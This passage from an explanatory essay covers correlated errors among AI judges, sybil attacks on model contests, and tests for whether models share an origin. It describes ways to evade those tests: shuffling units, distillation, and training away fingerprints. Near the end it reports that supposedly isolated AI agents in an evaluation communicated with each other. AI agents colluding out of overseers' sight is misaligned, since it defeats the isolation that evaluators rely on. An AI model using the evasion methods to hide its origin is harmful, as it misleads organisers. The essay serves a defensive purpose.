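Shared mistakes also make an attacker's work easier. If five of eight honest entries are right and the other three choose the same wrong answer, an attacker needs only three entries to make that answer win, instead of the nine needed if all eight were right.

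A simple formula shows how much correlation costs. Suppose each entry's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation r. The average of n errors then has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, compared with σ²/n if they were independent. So n entries are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With 20 entries and a correlation of 0.5, this is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. More entries would barely help, because the figure can never exceed 1/r, which here is 2.

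*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers that judged how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Standard methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when given the correct answers. Buterin's rule for weighting entries would face the same limit if all the entrants used similar models, although it does pay people to enter something different.

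Other studies found similar figures. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, though the panel did outperform each of its members. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026), small models' rough numerical estimates had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 such entries would be equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used votes from 28 models on four tasks, and its model of shared errors implies that even a very large committee would still make some mistakes.

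The studies disagree about how much a shared model family matters. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) found 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them among 17 models that answer questions about images. The study of numerical estimates found no clear difference. Using models from different families probably helps, but they still share many mistakes.

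It is hard to detect a common owner by looking for shared errors, because entries can make the same errors independently. The errors of Kohli's nine judges were so correlated that the panel was equivalent to two independent judges, even though nobody had copied anything.

### Tests for a common origin

An organiser who holds the models can compare their weights instead. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests of whether two models began training from separate random starting points. The first test uses the order of the units, or neurons, in a network's hidden layers. As the work on trojan detectors showed, this order is arbitrary in a model trained from scratch, but a model fine-tuned from another normally keeps the original model's order. The test pairs each unit in one model with its closest match in the other and checks whether the two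 units in each pair have the same position.

Zhu and colleagues tried this test on 21 models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs and flagged none of the other 141. Fine-tuning did little to hide the relationship. The test still linked one model to its original after further training on 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a third of the amount used to train the original.

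The organiser can also choose the rate of false alarms, provided training treated all the units alike. A contest with 1,000 entries has about half a million pairs, so a cutoff of one in a thousand would wrongly link about 500 pairs if all the entries were unrelated. But the related pairs gave such extreme results that the organiser could use a cutoff of one in a trillion and expect almost no false matches.

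An owner can defeat this test by shuffling the units, which doesn't change how the model behaves. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test for networks in which two sets of weights feed each unit. Shuffling the units must reorder both sets in the same way, so the test matches the two models' units using each set separately and checks whether the matchings agree. It again found all 69 related pairs, and its results for the other 141 pairs looked like chance. It also worked after the researchers retrained any one of a related model's 32 layers from scratch. But this test has no mathematical guarantee, and a determined owner might find a way around it.

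Neither test catches distillation, in which an owner trains a new model to imitate another model's answers. The new model has its own random starting point, so it passes both tests as independent. Distillation takes much more work than renaming a file, but an owner competing for a large prize may think it worthwhile.

If entrants submit only answers, or run their models on their own servers, the organiser has to rely on outputs. Zhu and colleagues compared how pairs of models predict the next word and found this an unreliable way to tell whether the models are related. In their results for Llama 2, any cutoff loose enough to catch all four descendants tested would also have flagged three of the four unrelated models.

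Shared wrong answers may be more informative when agreement is extremely high. In Kim and colleagues' data, two closely related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Agreement that high would justify asking the two owners for an explanation. Low agreement doesn't prove independence, though, because further training can make related models answer differently.

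Fingerprint tests also rely on a model's outputs. A developer trains its model to give an unusual reply to a secret prompt, then checks whether a suspected copy gives the same reply. False alarms should be rare if the reply is odd enough. Missed copies are a bigger worry, because a fingerprint is in effect a harmless trojan, and experiments by Zhan and colleagues suggest that further training can largely remove one if the builder hasn't prepared the model to withstand it. A distilled copy would probably lose the fingerprint unless the secret prompt was among its training examples. An organiser can use this test only if the original developer planted a fingerprint and shares the secret.

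### Common origin and common ownership

Even a perfect test of origin can't show who owns an entry. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2, which was made by Mistral's rival Meta. Of the 21 models in their main experiment, 12 were fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 from various companies and research groups. If these had been separate contest entries, an organiser who treated every match as a sybil would have accused many honest people.

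It is just as easy to mistake two entries from the same owner for independent ones. One owner can build two entries on different public models, and every origin test will correctly show that the models are unrelated.

A match is still a reason to investigate, especially under rules such as You-Rank-We-Rank that depend on knowing which models share a producer. The organiser should first check whether both entries descend from a well-known public model. If they do, it could subtract that model's weights from each entry's and compare the builders' changes. Unrelated builders may well both start from Llama 2, but they are unlikely to make nearly identical changes to it.

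The organiser could also limit the influence of related entries without deciding who owns them. Bugaud gave each model family a single vote. On one benchmark, the ordinary weighted vote scored zero on 2.5% of the questions, though the best model scored 79% on them. Voting by family scored 26% on those questions. But a refined version raised overall accuracy by 0.5 percentage points on that benchmark and lowered it by 0.6 on another, where the largest family was particularly good at reading text in images.

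Voting by family would make an attack somewhat harder. If eight honest entries came from eight families, an attacker could put two entries into each of five families, outvote the honest member in each, and control five of the eight votes. That takes ten entries instead of the nine needed if every entry had its own vote, but the attacker has to build on five different models instead of copying one. Voting by family also puts honest entrants who build on a popular model at a disadvantage, because they have to share its vote with strangers.

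Entries with separate owners and origins can still influence one another while they run. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated. A common supplier can also link entries that never contact each other, as the cases about shared pricing software suggest. An organiser who wants to count answers as independent therefore has to control what the entries can access while they run, including any shared storage or software services.
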